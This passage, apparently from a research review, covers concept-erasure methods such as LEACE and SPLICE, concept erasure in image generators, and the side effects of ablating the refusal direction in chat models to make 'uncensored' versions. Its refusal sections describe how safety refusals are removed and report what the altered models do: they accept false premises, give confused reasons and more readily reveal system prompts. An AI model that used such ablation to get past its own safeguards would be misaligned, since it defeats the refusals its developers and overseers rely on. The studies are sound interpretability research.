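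When large weights are penalized, a classifier incurs a smaller penalty for using the task information in the SPLICE output than in the LEACE output. To give x₂ a total weight of 1, a classifier on the LEACE output needs a weight of 1 on the second number. On the SPLICE output it can use the weights (0.48, 0.64), because 0.75 × 0.48 + 0.64 = 1. The squared length of these weights is 0.64, compared with 1 for LEACE.

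The choice matters most for a frozen language model, whose later layers can't adjust their weights. Suppose a fixed layer calculates a task score with the weights (0.6, 0.8). After LEACE the score is 0.8x₂, and after SPLICE it is 1.25x₂:

| | Original | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ | 0.8x₂ | 1.25x₂ |
| Covariance with the task | 1 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the score | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
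| Covariance divided by standard deviation | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

SPLICE restores the signal's strength but not its reliability, because the noise grows in proportion. The signal's strength still affects what a language model writes, since the chance of choosing a token depends on its score relative to the scores of all the others.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. They measured how well the models then predicted text in bits per byte, where lower is better. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 0.69 both before erasure and after random directions were erased. It scored 1.73 with LEACE and 3.24 with SAL, another erasure method. A predictor that uses only token frequencies and ignores context scores 2.90. The model did worse than this with SAL, which a loss of information alone can't explain.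 Its later layers were receiving activations unlike those they were trained on. An experimenter who had used only SAL would have greatly overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

### Biographies and pronouns

The standard test for these methods is Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labeled with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of them. They also measured the gender gap in recognition, which compares, for example, the share of female surgeons that a classifier correctly labels as surgeons with the share of male surgeons, and combines the differences across professions:

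| | Profession accuracy | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE, before refitting the classifier | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE and refitting | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Erasing gender lowered accuracy by at most two points. But refitting the classifier brought back most of the gender gap, even though gender was still linearly undetectable. Linear guardedness equalizes the average scores of men and women over all the biographies, but not among surgeons, and it does not control how many scores in each group fall above a cutoff.

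Holstege and colleagues ran the same kind of test with three erasers. Without retraining, accuracy fell from 81.3 percent to 78.4 with SAL and to 81.1 with LEACE or SPLICE. After retraining, all three scored between 81.5 and 81.6, with differences within the noise. Protecting the task therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy for all 28 professions together.

The researchers made the problem harder by varying how strongly profession correlated with gender in a training set of biographies of professors and non-professors. In the most extreme version, 90 percent of the men but only 10 percent of the women were professors. LEACE then kept only 7 percent of the squared covariance between the representation and the profession, SAL kept 0.1 percent, and SPLICE kept all of it by design. On test data in which profession and gender were unrelated, SPLICE's classifiers were more accurate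 than the others, and their advantage grew with the strength of the correlation in the training data. The advantage disappeared when the researchers weakened the penalty on large weights, as the theorem predicts.

Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, found the same equivalence on other data. They scored erasers by worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy for any combination of task label and concept. LEACE and SPLICE had identical scores on three of four datasets and differed by half a point on the fourth. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the type of bird usually matches the background, erasing the background concept cut worst-group accuracy from 57 to 14 percent. When Pont and Garth first trained a transformation to separate the bird's type from the background, worst-group accuracy after LEACE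 was 74 percent. This suggests that much of the loss comes from how the representation mixes the two concepts, which an eraser with a fixed kernel can't change.

For frozen language models, Holstege and colleagues used prompts such as "the plumber wanted that" and measured whether the model continued with "he" or "she". Each profession had a stereotype score and a factual score. "Plumber" is male by stereotype, whereas "waiter" is male by definition. They tried to remove the influence of the stereotype and keep that of the fact. Before the erasure, one more point on the stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0 in three Llama models. All three erasers reduced this to between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 means no influence. The multipliers for the factual score were:

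| Model | Original | SAL | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 15.7 | 5.9 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 20.2 | 4.8 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 19.0 | 3.5 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Holstege and colleagues count a higher multiplier as a success because the model then relies more on facts. The result is less clear if the aim is to leave factual gender as it was. In both Llama 2 models, LEACE stayed closer to the original multiplier than SPLICE, which raised it by more than 50%. When they applied SPLICE to the last nine layers of the smaller model, the multiplier reached 78.

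Such overshooting would follow from SPLICE preserving the original covariance with the factual score. Stereotypes and facts overlap in the training professions, so part of that covariance came from the stereotype. When SPLICE removes the stereotype's contribution, the factual contribution has to grow to keep the total the same. The weight on x₂ rises from 0.8 to 1.25 in the two-number example for the same reason.

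They also tested the models on Winobias, whose sentences pair two professions with a pronoun, as in "The mechanic gave the clerk a present because he won the lottery." The model has to name who the pronoun refers to. Half of the 792 test sentences fit the gender stereotype and half go against it. In two of the three Llama models, SPLICE improved accuracy more than LEACE or SAL did, especially on sentences that go against the stereotype. But accuracy fell as they applied SPLICE to more layers, possibly because it had to preserve the covariance with 40 professions at once, which leaves less freedom to keep the change small.

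### What nonlinear classifiers can still recover

Giving two groups equal averages prevents only linear classifiers from telling them apart. Suppose that on one coordinate, half of the men's biographies score −1 and half score 1, while all the women's score 0. Both averages are 0, so the covariance with gender is 0 and LEACE would change nothing. A classifier that squares the score can still identify gender perfectly.

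Hiding the concept from nonlinear classifiers requires making the groups' whole distributions alike, which costs far more. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compared their method, LEOPARD, with two earlier ones, FaRM and KRaM, on BERT's representations of the Bias in Bios texts. LEOPARD searches for a projection after which the two groups have nearly the same distribution, and the experimenter chooses how many dimensions to keep. A small neural network then tried to recover gender and profession:

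| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD after LEACE, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Guessing without the text | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing gender prediction to near chance lowered profession accuracy by 14 to 29 points, compared with one or two points for LEACE in the linear test. The size of this loss depends on the data. On tweets balanced so that dialect and sentiment were unrelated, FaRM and KRaM cut the network's accuracy on dialect from 88 to 54 percent, while accuracy on sentiment fell by only two points.

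These scores apply only to the classifiers the researchers tried. Akbari and colleagues found that nonlinear erasers left men and women distinguishable within each profession, so a suitable classifier could partly recover gender. They also report that their method, Obliviator, preserved more task information when applied to more capable models, whose representations separate concepts better.

Belrose and colleagues doubt that any general method can hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information. In principle, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, and an erasure method would have to break the encryption to find it.

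### Erasing a concept from an image generator

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image step by step, guided by a text prompt. Developers erase concepts from these models to stop them from producing, for example, copyrighted characters or pornography. Unlike LEACE, these erasure methods usually change the model's weights, and researchers judge them by the images the model produces afterward.

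In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) tested six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colors and materials to get 5,056 prompts, from "a car" to "a small red wooden car." The objects belong to 11 categories, such as vehicles and furniture. They generated four images per prompt with each edited model and used other models to check what the images showed.

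After erasing "car", a generator should also fail to draw a red car but should still draw a bus. Saha and colleagues therefore divided the prompts into a set to erase, which contains the target and its variants, and a set to preserve. In a separate test of attribute leakage, they asked for two objects and gave an attribute only to the erased one, as in "a blue couch and a potted plant", and checked whether the plant turned blue. The results, in percent of images according to one of the checking models, were:

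| Method | Concepts to erase still appear | Concepts to preserve appear | Attribute appears on the preserved object |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 92 | 35 |
| UCE | 30 | 67 | 52 |
| RECE | 23 | 58 | 57 |
| MACE | 29 | 55 | 59 |
| AdvUnlearn | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| ESD | 33 | 54 | 61 |
| SPM | 34 | 53 | 61 |

The preserved concepts lost 25 to 39 points. SPM erased the least and also preserved the least, so more thorough erasure did not always mean more damage.

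In the attribute test, the model edited with RECE drew the erased object with its attribute in about 24 percent of images and moved the attribute to the preserved object in about 57 percent. The unedited model moved the attribute in 35 percent of images, so the edit added 22 points. Across the six methods, this increase ranged from 17 to 26 points.

Part of this effect may come from the erased object's absence rather than from damage to the preserved object. If the couch is missing from the picture, the word "blue" can apply only to the preserved object. In one example, the researchers erased "bench" and prompted the model for a wooden bench and a bird. The model's attention for the word "wooden" moved to the bird, and it drew a wooden bird. Giving the unedited model a prompt that mentions the attribute without the erased object would help show how much of the leakage comes from the edit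 itself.

The sequence of the edits also mattered. Saha and colleagues erased the concept "couch" and all 63 of its variants, such as "red couch" and "large couch". When they erased them all in one step, the generator still drew couches. Erasing them one at a time removed couches much more effectively. The list of treatments z is the same in both cases, with a 1 for every variant, so an experimenter who erases several concepts has to record the sequence of edits as well as the list.

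### Does the damage fade with distance?

In field experiments, spillovers often weaken with distance, so researchers can treat far-off villages as unaffected. Researchers could use semantic closeness between concepts in the same way, as the basis of an exposure mapping. Saha and colleagues measured semantic closeness both by the cosine similarity between the numerical representations of two prompts and by the number of attributes that must change to turn one prompt into the other.

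On both measures, accuracy on the preserved concepts was lowest near the erased concept and rose with distance for every method. Erasing "blue couch" with any of the methods, for instance, left the model unable to draw a blue chair.

But the damage seems to extend beyond the nearest neighbors. With 79 objects in 11 categories, only about 8 percent of the other objects share a category with the erased one. If erasure removed all of these and nothing else, the average for preserved concepts would fall by about 7 points, but it fell by 25 to 39. Much of the loss must therefore fall on objects from other categories, some of which share an attribute with the target. This means that a bus or a fork is not a safe control for erasing "car".

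The intended effect fades in the same way. The methods erased the target and its closest variants but often missed more distant ones, so a generator that could no longer draw "a bird" still drew "a red bird." Erasing a category failed almost completely. After the researchers erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle in 92 to 95 percent of images, compared with 96 percent for the unedited model. If edits spread by similarity regardless of concept boundaries, an edit to "car" that is strong enough to erase "a red car" will probably damage "a red bus" as well.

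Evidence from 2026 adds little on how damage fades with distance in meaning from the erased concept. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) reports that most existing benchmarks measure how strongly a method erases a concept, with limited coverage of similar but distinct concepts. It also warns that methods which learn from example images may suppress concepts that look like the target but are unrelated in meaning, for instance because they share its shape or pose. An experimenter who measured only distance in meaning would then miss some of the damage, and would need to measure visual similarity too.

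### Lost information and changed behavior

Researchers who study representations and those who study image generators use similar words for different measurements. Naowarat and colleagues measure damage by erasing one concept and training a classifier to predict another from what remains. They call the resulting error rate "interference", but it is a loss of information, not interference in the statisticians' sense. Pont and Garth use the share of a concept's predictability that disappears when another concept is erased:

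loss = 1 − (predictability after erasure / predictability before erasure)

If each concept is a single number and predictability means the variance explained by a linear fit, this loss equals the squared cosine between the two whitened covariances. In the example with a cosine of 0.6, erasing either the concept or the task removes 36 percent of the linear information about the other. Like cosine similarity, this loss is symmetric, so it can't predict the reversals found under steering.

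Erasing information from a model can leave its behavior almost unchanged. Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic probing experiment on BERT, erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time. With LEACE, the model's ability to fill in missing words changed only slightly until layer 8, and the largest drop came at layer 11. Earlier work had found that linear classifiers identify parts of speech best from earlier layers, but removing the linear information there did little harm, perhaps because later layers could work it out again from the surrounding words.

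Iterative nullspace projection had its largest effect at layer 6, which would have suggested a different conclusion about where BERT uses parts of speech. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 of the representation's 768 dimensions, compared with 17 for LEACE, yet a classifier could still partly detect the concept. Much of the change in behavior may therefore have come from losing other information.

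Steering can also change behavior without removing information, since subtracting αv restores the original activation exactly. A classifier retrained at that layer would detect every concept as well as before, so a test based on such classifiers would show no damage, even if the steering made the model less safe against jailbreaks. Ablation does lose information, because the removed component can't be recovered from the new activation. How much the model's behavior changes still depends on what the later layers used that component for.

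## What else changes when the refusal direction is removed?

Ablating the refusal direction removes one component from every activation, and later layers may have used that component for more than refusing. Arditi and colleagues concluded that later layers mostly hadn't, reporting "minimal effect on other capabilities" after removing the direction from 13 chat models. People who publish "uncensored" versions of open models rely on that claim because it implies that users get the original model without its refusals.

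### What the benchmarks showed

Arditi and colleagues compared each altered model with its original on six standard tests. Averaging their results over the 13 models gives these changes, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 |
| ARC | School science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 |
| WinoGrande | Working out what a pronoun refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 |
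| TinyHellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 |

In the first five rows, most of the changes are too small to distinguish from noise. The main exceptions are a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which lost 2.0 points on MMLU and 6.3 on GSM8K, and a 34-billion-parameter Yi model, which lost a little over a point on each of MMLU and WinoGrande.

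On TruthfulQA, by contrast, the score fell in all 13 models. If rises and falls were equally likely, this would happen about once in 8,000 tries, although models from the same family aren't independent. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of the questions concern misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters corrected the premise, while the altered one called it "the eternal question" and suggested reasons for a cover-up.

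Rejecting a false premise is arguably a mild form of refusal. If so, part of the drop in accuracy is a change in the targeted attribute rather than a side effect. But the drop still harms someone who asks about UFOs and wants an accurate answer.

All six benchmarks have right answers, so they measure what a model can do. They can't detect a change in disposition, such as how much a model hedges or how readily it takes a risk when no answer is clearly right. The researchers also ran the tests without the chat format in which people use these models, following the practice of a public leaderboard.

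Arditi and colleagues' evidence on ordinary conversation consists of sample replies from one model, the same 8-billion-parameter Llama. Its answers to harmless instructions were almost identical before and after the refusal direction was removed. However, one sample hints at a wider change. Asked which of five requests it would reject, the altered model chose the same three as the original, but the reasons it gave no longer made sense. For example, its reason for declining to explain a Molotov cocktail was that the question was factual and not creative. The researchers say that each of their measures of coherence is flawed in some way, and they invite more rigorous analysis.

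### 21,600 bets on the stock market

Fafuła measured disposition directly, using the stock-picking task described earlier as a check on refusals. The four models were a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion, and an altered version of each. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read a fixed file of analysts' briefs and a debate, then predicted whether a company's shares would rise or fall over the following week. Each model made 5,400 predictions, five for each of 60 Warsaw stocks in each of 18 weeks.

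Weekly changes in share prices are close to random, so a consistent difference between two models reflects inclination rather than skill. The original models never refused the task, so any difference between a model and its altered version is a side effect.

Each model also stated its confidence, chose a time horizon and wrote a sentence criticizing its own decision. Relative to the originals, the altered models changed as follows (95 percent confidence intervals in parentheses):

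| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | +12.2 points (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 points (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.68 → 2.73 | 3.46 → 1.29 |
| Words such as "although", per 100 words | 0.79 → 2.18 | 1.29 → 2.28 |
| Length of the self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |
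| Decisions with a one-week horizon | Almost no change | About 95% → 55% |

The intervals come from resampling whole weeks rather than single decisions, and the increase in optimism is still clear with only 18 weeks. It appeared in 16 of the 18 weeks in each family, and the other weeks were within 2.3 points of zero. The main index's 15.4 percent gain over the period can't explain the increase, because both versions of a model were given the same evidence, and the altered versions were also more optimistic than the originals in weeks when the market fell (by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen).

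The same kind of edit changed stated confidence a great deal in Qwen and only slightly in Gemma. Qwen's average rose by more than a tenth of the scale, while Gemma's fell by less than a hundredth. Fafuła infers from Gemma's drop that removing refusals did more than uncover the models' existing judgments, since that alone should have made both more confident. This inference is less secure because the drop is so small. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower did grow from 16 to 30 percent, but Fafuła chose that cutoff after seeing the data.

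The altered Gemma stated lower confidence than the original, but it reversed itself no more often when asked to repeat a decision. Its bets showed no skill. They did better than the original's in rising weeks and worse in falling ones, as one would expect from a model that bets on rises more often.

### Which predictions held

Fafuła had registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism succeeded.

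The second prediction was that the altered models would less often report a confidence of 0.45 or lower. At most 0.2 percent of decisions fell that low in any of the four models, so there was almost nothing to count. The third was that the altered models would use fewer words of doubt. Fafuła had promised to finalize the list of words before the experiment but did so only afterward, which makes this result exploratory. The result also depends on which words are on the list. If it includes "although" and similar words, the altered Gemma uses slightly more words of doubt than the original (4.90 per 100 words, up from 4.47), while the altered Qwen still uses fewer. The plan mentioned length only as something to record, without a prediction.

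Loss of ability doesn't seem to explain the shift in optimism. Qwen followed the required format equally well before and after the removal on every check. Gemma got somewhat worse on one check, which required it to name a specific price or level that would change its mind. It did so in 85 percent of cases after the removal, down from 95 percent.

However, Fafuła did not test a model altered along a random direction as a control, so the results show that these altered models bet differently, but not that removing the refusal direction caused the difference. Both altered models came from the same publisher, which has published only part of its procedure. The models made every decision in Polish, in one role and on one kind of question. They may have become more optimistic about stocks in particular, or more positive about anything they were asked to judge.

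### False findings from compression and formatting

A downloaded model whose refusal direction has been removed can also differ from the original in other ways. Fafuła encountered this twice, and both times the result looked publishable.

With uncompressed weights, the altered Gemma reported low confidence more often than the original. In the earlier pilot, the altered model almost never reported low confidence and so seemed more certain, but the two models had been compressed with different quantizers (compression tools). The only pilot finding that held up with uncompressed weights was that the altered model used fewer words expressing doubt.

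The second problem was the outdated chat template that garbled the altered Gemma's instructions. Fafuła found it by checking how many tokens each model had received. Reading the template files would not have been enough to show that the prompts differed, because the altered Qwen also came with a different template, yet it produced the same prompts as the original for all 1,080 combinations of stock and week. When Fafuła reran Gemma with the correct template, the effect on optimism became stronger.

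Such differences confound a researcher's attempt to learn what the refusal direction does. But a company that installs the altered model gets the old template along with the new weights, so the garbled instructions are a real side effect for its customers.

### What models report about themselves

Two experiments with altered models looked at self-reports, with opposite results.

In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) forced models to begin replies to harmful requests with either text generated by other language models or a stock phrase, then asked the models, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" A model that recognizes the interference should say it meant its ordinary replies more often than its forced ones, and the difference between the two rates measures recognition. A Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters said it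 meant about 87 percent of its ordinary replies and 13 percent of its forced ones, a gap of 74 points.

Removing the refusal direction brought the gap to within 6 points of zero in all six altered models, while their MMLU scores stayed within 2.1 percent of the original models' scores.

Nguyen and colleagues did use placebos. In the four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, removing a random direction also closed part of the gap. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it closed about as much as removing the refusal direction did. The effects were clearly different only in a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters, where removing random directions left an average gap of 17.6 points across ten directions, close to the original gap, and removing the refusal direction left 2.4. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that recognition does not depend only on the refusal direction. Their placebo results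 are also a reason for caution about Fafuła's result, since removing an arbitrary direction can evidently change a disposition too.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model by adding a vector for a concept such as "bread" to its activations and asking whether it detected an injected thought. The original model detected 10.8 percent of the injections and gave no false alarms. Without its refusal direction, it detected 63.8 percent and gave false alarms 7.3 percent of the time. The share of injections it both detected and correctly named rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. Four other models changed in a similar way.

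The researchers suspect that training teaches chat models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial is linked to refusal. Fine-tuning models to affirm such states also raised detection, which is consistent with that explanation. More accurate self-reports are hard to call damage, but the altered model lost coherence when the injections were stronger.

The same kind of edit made one model worse at denying that it meant words it was forced to write, and better at detecting an injected thought. Perhaps the edit just makes the model more likely to answer yes, whether the question is "Did you mean to say that?" or "Do you detect an injected thought?" That would explain the first result but only a small part of the second, because yes answers rose by 53 points with an injection and by 7 without one. A cross-effect matrix with a single column for self-knowledge would average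 the loss and the gain, and might show no change.

### Is refusal one behavior?

Everything so far assumes that refusal is a single behavior with a single direction. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested this with eleven kinds of refusal in three models. Some requests were harmful, while others were incomplete, were impossible to answer, or treated the model as if it had a body. The eleven directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

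Steering along any of these directions at high strength made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, but the wording of the refusals differed. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, while the one for requests that humanize the model produced reminders that it isn't human.

Removing a direction separated the kinds of refusal more clearly. Without the safety-refusal direction, the models largely stopped refusing on safety grounds but still refused about 30 to 50 percent of the requests in the non-safety groups. This is geometrically plausible, because if two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.5, removing the direction of one leaves √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87 percent, of the other's length.

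The kinds of refusal still overlap. Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations down into features, and found a small core active across many kinds of refusal and a longer list specific to one or a few. Removing a direction that reflected all eleven kinds suppressed most refusals in all three models.

Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, compared two kinds of refusal in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. One kind answers harmful requests, and the other answers questions about the model itself, such as "What is your exact system prompt?" The two directions were about 75 degrees apart. The researchers then removed groups of features associated with each kind, midway through the network. The refusal rates changed by these amounts, in percentage points:

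| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | −45 | 0 |
| Self-reference | −5 | −65 |

This is a small cross-effect matrix, and its interpretation depends on how the behaviors are listed. If refusal is a single entry, the two interventions lower it by an average of 22.5 and 35 points, and neither has a cross-effect. If the two kinds of refusal have separate entries, both interventions are fairly precise. That precision disappeared at a later layer, where removing the harm features raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 points on a scale from 0 to 5, nearly as much as the 0.75-point increase for harmful requests.

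These numbers come from 10 to 20 prompts of each kind, and the interval around the 0.65 runs from 0.05 to 1.35. The 65-point drop is also partly due to counting refusals by matching characteristic phrases. When an LLM judge classified the responses, outright refusals of questions about the model fell only from 65 to 40 percent, and evasive answers replaced most of the refusals that disappeared.

When the researchers added the direction for harmful requests while the model answered questions about itself, the model kept refusing but gave different reasons. A yes-or-no refusal score would miss this change, which is the study's main finding. Safety phrases rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.1 to 2.2 under random directions. When asked for its system prompt, the model now replied that revealing it would be "irresponsible and harmful". Adding the self-reference direction to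 harmful requests had a much weaker effect, another case in which two attributes affect each other unequally.

A developer therefore has to say which refusals an intervention is meant to remove before anyone can count its side effects:

| Possible change | If the target is refusing harmful requests | If the target is every kind of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The model reveals its system prompt | Collateral | Target |
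| It guesses when a request is incomplete | Collateral | Target |
| It accepts a false premise | Collateral | Debatable |
| It bets more often on rising stocks | Collateral | Collateral |

The broader target makes the same intervention appear to have fewer side effects. It also hides a drawback, because few people who want a model to stop lecturing them also want it to guess what they meant.

### Does moral judgment survive?

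Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that ablating the refusal direction in OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, did almost no damage to its moral judgment. The ablation might have done so if the model refused because it recognized that a request was wrong. Refusals fell from 25 percent to zero, while the moral-judgment score was 0.73 with the ablation and 0.75 without it. A classifier could still identify moral content perfectly from the activations.

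OLMo refused little even before the ablation, though. Llama 3.1 8B refuses far more readily, and removing its refusal direction lowered the accuracy of its moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60. Random ablations left accuracy at about 0.75, so the loss is specific to the refusal direction. Using a benchmark with different tests, Siu and colleagues also found that removing refusal hurt moral judgment badly in this Llama model but barely in a Qwen model.

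Reblitz-Richardson traces the difference to what each model's refusals depend on. The experiment took pairs of closely matched requests and copied part of the activations for one request into the run for the other. Restricting the copy to directions that carry moral content kept a certain share of its full effect:

| Model | Share of the effect on moral judgment | Share of the effect on refusal |
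|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 66% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 | 79% | 85% |

OLMo seems to refuse mainly in response to a narrower signal of harm, so removing refusal leaves most of its moral judgment intact. Llama's refusals draw on much the same moral content as its judgments, which makes the two harder to separate. The OLMo row comes from 42 pairs of requests, too few to firmly establish the gap between its two percentages. If the explanation is right, a developer could not tell in advance whether removing refusal would affect moral judgment, however carefully they defined the target, because that depends on how the particular model came to refuse.

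### How much rests on few models

Nguyen and colleagues found that benchmark scores stayed flat while dispositions shifted in the same six models. These findings are compatible. The claim of "minimal effect on other capabilities" may be roughly true of capabilities, but it doesn't cover dispositions.

It is much less certain how common the shifts are. The evidence on betting comes from two pairs of models and one task, and the clearest evidence on moral judgment comes from three models. None of the altered models in the studies of disposition had more than 32 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion, but only on benchmarks that can't detect such shifts. The results also differ in sign or size between models often enough that a finding in Gemma doesn't reliably predict what will happen in Qwen.

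The published results also have a selection problem. Researchers studied self-reports and moral judgment because they had reason to expect a change there, and null results on less interesting behaviors are less likely to be published. Siu and colleagues came closest to a broad survey, with 18 datasets. Nobody has yet scored models with and without their refusal direction on a long list of behaviors fixed in advance, like Ong and colleagues' list of 67, so the share of dispositions that don't change is unknown.

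## Do methods built to spare other behaviors work?

A method built to protect other behaviors should have smaller cross-effects than ordinary steering when both change the target behavior by the same amount. Several recent methods pass some version of this test. A harder test is whether the protection extends to behaviors that played no part in building the method, and few researchers have tried it.

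### Correcting for overlap between directions

Pan and colleagues steer a model toward several values at once. The user supplies a list of weights w, one for each value, so (1, 0, 0, 0) asks for more of the first value and no change in the others. Ordinary steering uses these weights as steering strengths. If the directions overlap, it also moves the activation along the directions for the other values. To prevent this, Pan and colleagues calculate a matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product dᵢ·dⱼ, and use the strengths

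α = G⁻¹w

Take two unit directions with a dot product of 0.7 and a request for the first value only, so that w = (1, 0). Ordinary steering adds d₁, which moves the activation by 0.7 along d₂. The corrected strengths are

α = (1, −0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) ≈ (1.96, −1.37)

The push is now 1.96d₁ − 1.37d₂. Its component along d₁ is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1, as requested, and its component along d₂ is 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0. But its length rises from 1 to √1.96 ≈ 1.40. If the dot product of the two directions is c, the length is 1/√(1 − c²), so the squared length grows in the same way as the change that SPLICE makes when a concept and a task are hard to separate. At a dot product of 0.87, the length is about 2. In the first example, an experimenter who keeps the length at 1 to avoid garbling the text gets only 71 percent of the requested movement.

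Pan and colleagues tested the correction on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 200 questions about climate. The four values were scientific accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and obligations to future generations. An LLM judge compared each steered reply with an unsteered one and picked the reply that emphasized a given value more, with ties counting as half. A rate of 50 percent therefore means no change. Their summary measure is

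net steering effect = target effect − average spillover

where the target effect is the steered reply's win rate on the target value and spillover is its average win rate on the other three. The main results were:

| Source of the directions | Strengths | Target effect | Spillover | Net steering effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | w | 55.2% | 49.4% | 5.9% |
| Persona prompts | G⁻¹w | 56.8% | 42.9% | 14.0% |
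| Classifiers | w | 55.5% | 49.7% | 5.8% |

The correction more than doubled the net steering effect but raised the target effect by only 1.6 points. Most of the gain came from replies that emphasized the other values less than unsteered replies did. The average win rate on those values was 0.6 points from the neutral 50 percent under ordinary steering and 7.1 points from it with the correction. When the target was social justice, the average win rate on the other three values fell to 37 percent, which would be a side effect for a user who wanted more about social justice and no change elsewhere.

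Human raters, by contrast, saw the improvement mainly in the target value. In a blind comparison of 240 pairs, they picked the steered reply as the one that emphasized the target value more 33 percent of the time with the correction and 15 percent without it. For the other values, the rates were 14 percent with the correction and 12 percent without it. Ties counted against the steered reply, so 50 percent is not the neutral point. The sample is also small.

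The correction gave a cleaner result when Pan and colleagues instead used directions extracted with principal component analysis. It raised the target effect from 53.3 to 57.5 percent and left spillover at about 49.5 percent.

The classifier directions were already nearly perpendicular, so they needed almost no correction. Pan and colleagues conclude that such directions detect values but hardly steer them. In their larger model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the classifier directions had a net steering effect of 0.1 percent, which fits that conclusion. But all the methods were weak in that model. The correction raised the net effect of the persona directions from about 1 percent to 3 or 4 percent. In the smaller model, however, the classifier directions did about as well as the uncorrected persona directions.

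The correction also helped with up to twelve climate values and with a new set of values from medical ethics, where the net effect rose from 2.5 to 14.2 percent. Each replication used new directions for its own values, so the results show that the procedure transfers, but not that it protects values left out of G. The procedure has trouble with requests for two similar values. When Pan and colleagues asked for social justice and obligations to future generations together, the net effect was 15.5 percent with ordinary steering and 3.5 percent with corrected steering.

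Apart from the listed values, the evaluation covered only writing quality, which the correction hardly changed. It did not test refusals, sycophancy or general knowledge, and its accuracy score measures emphasis on evidence rather than whether the reply is true. A plain instruction to emphasize the target value did about as well as the correction, with a net effect of 16.9 percent.

### Why perpendicular directions still interfere

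In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) tested whether removing the overlap between directions also separates the behaviors. They steered two 8-billion-parameter models, one Llama and one Mistral, toward and away from five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An LLM judge rated the models' replies to interview questions from 1 to 5 on all five traits. The researchers then repeated the test with directions adjusted to be exactly perpendicular.

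With the original directions, steering Llama toward openness rather than away from it raised its openness score by 3.1 points and lowered its neuroticism score by 3.5. With perpendicular directions, these changes were 2.9 and 3.0 points, so the side effect shrank but was still larger than the intended effect. The largest side effect of steering each trait, averaged over the five traits, fell from 3.1 to 2.9 points in Llama and from 2.6 to 2.2 in Mistral.

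Making the directions perpendicular may also have made the replies less fluent. When steered toward openness, they scored about 4.4 for fluency with the perpendicular directions, compared with 5.0 for the original directions in an earlier paper.

A three-point difference is close to the maximum of four on this scale, so the steering was very strong. Weaker steering might separate the traits better. The judge may also rate a cheerful, helpful reply as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic, whichever steering direction produced it.

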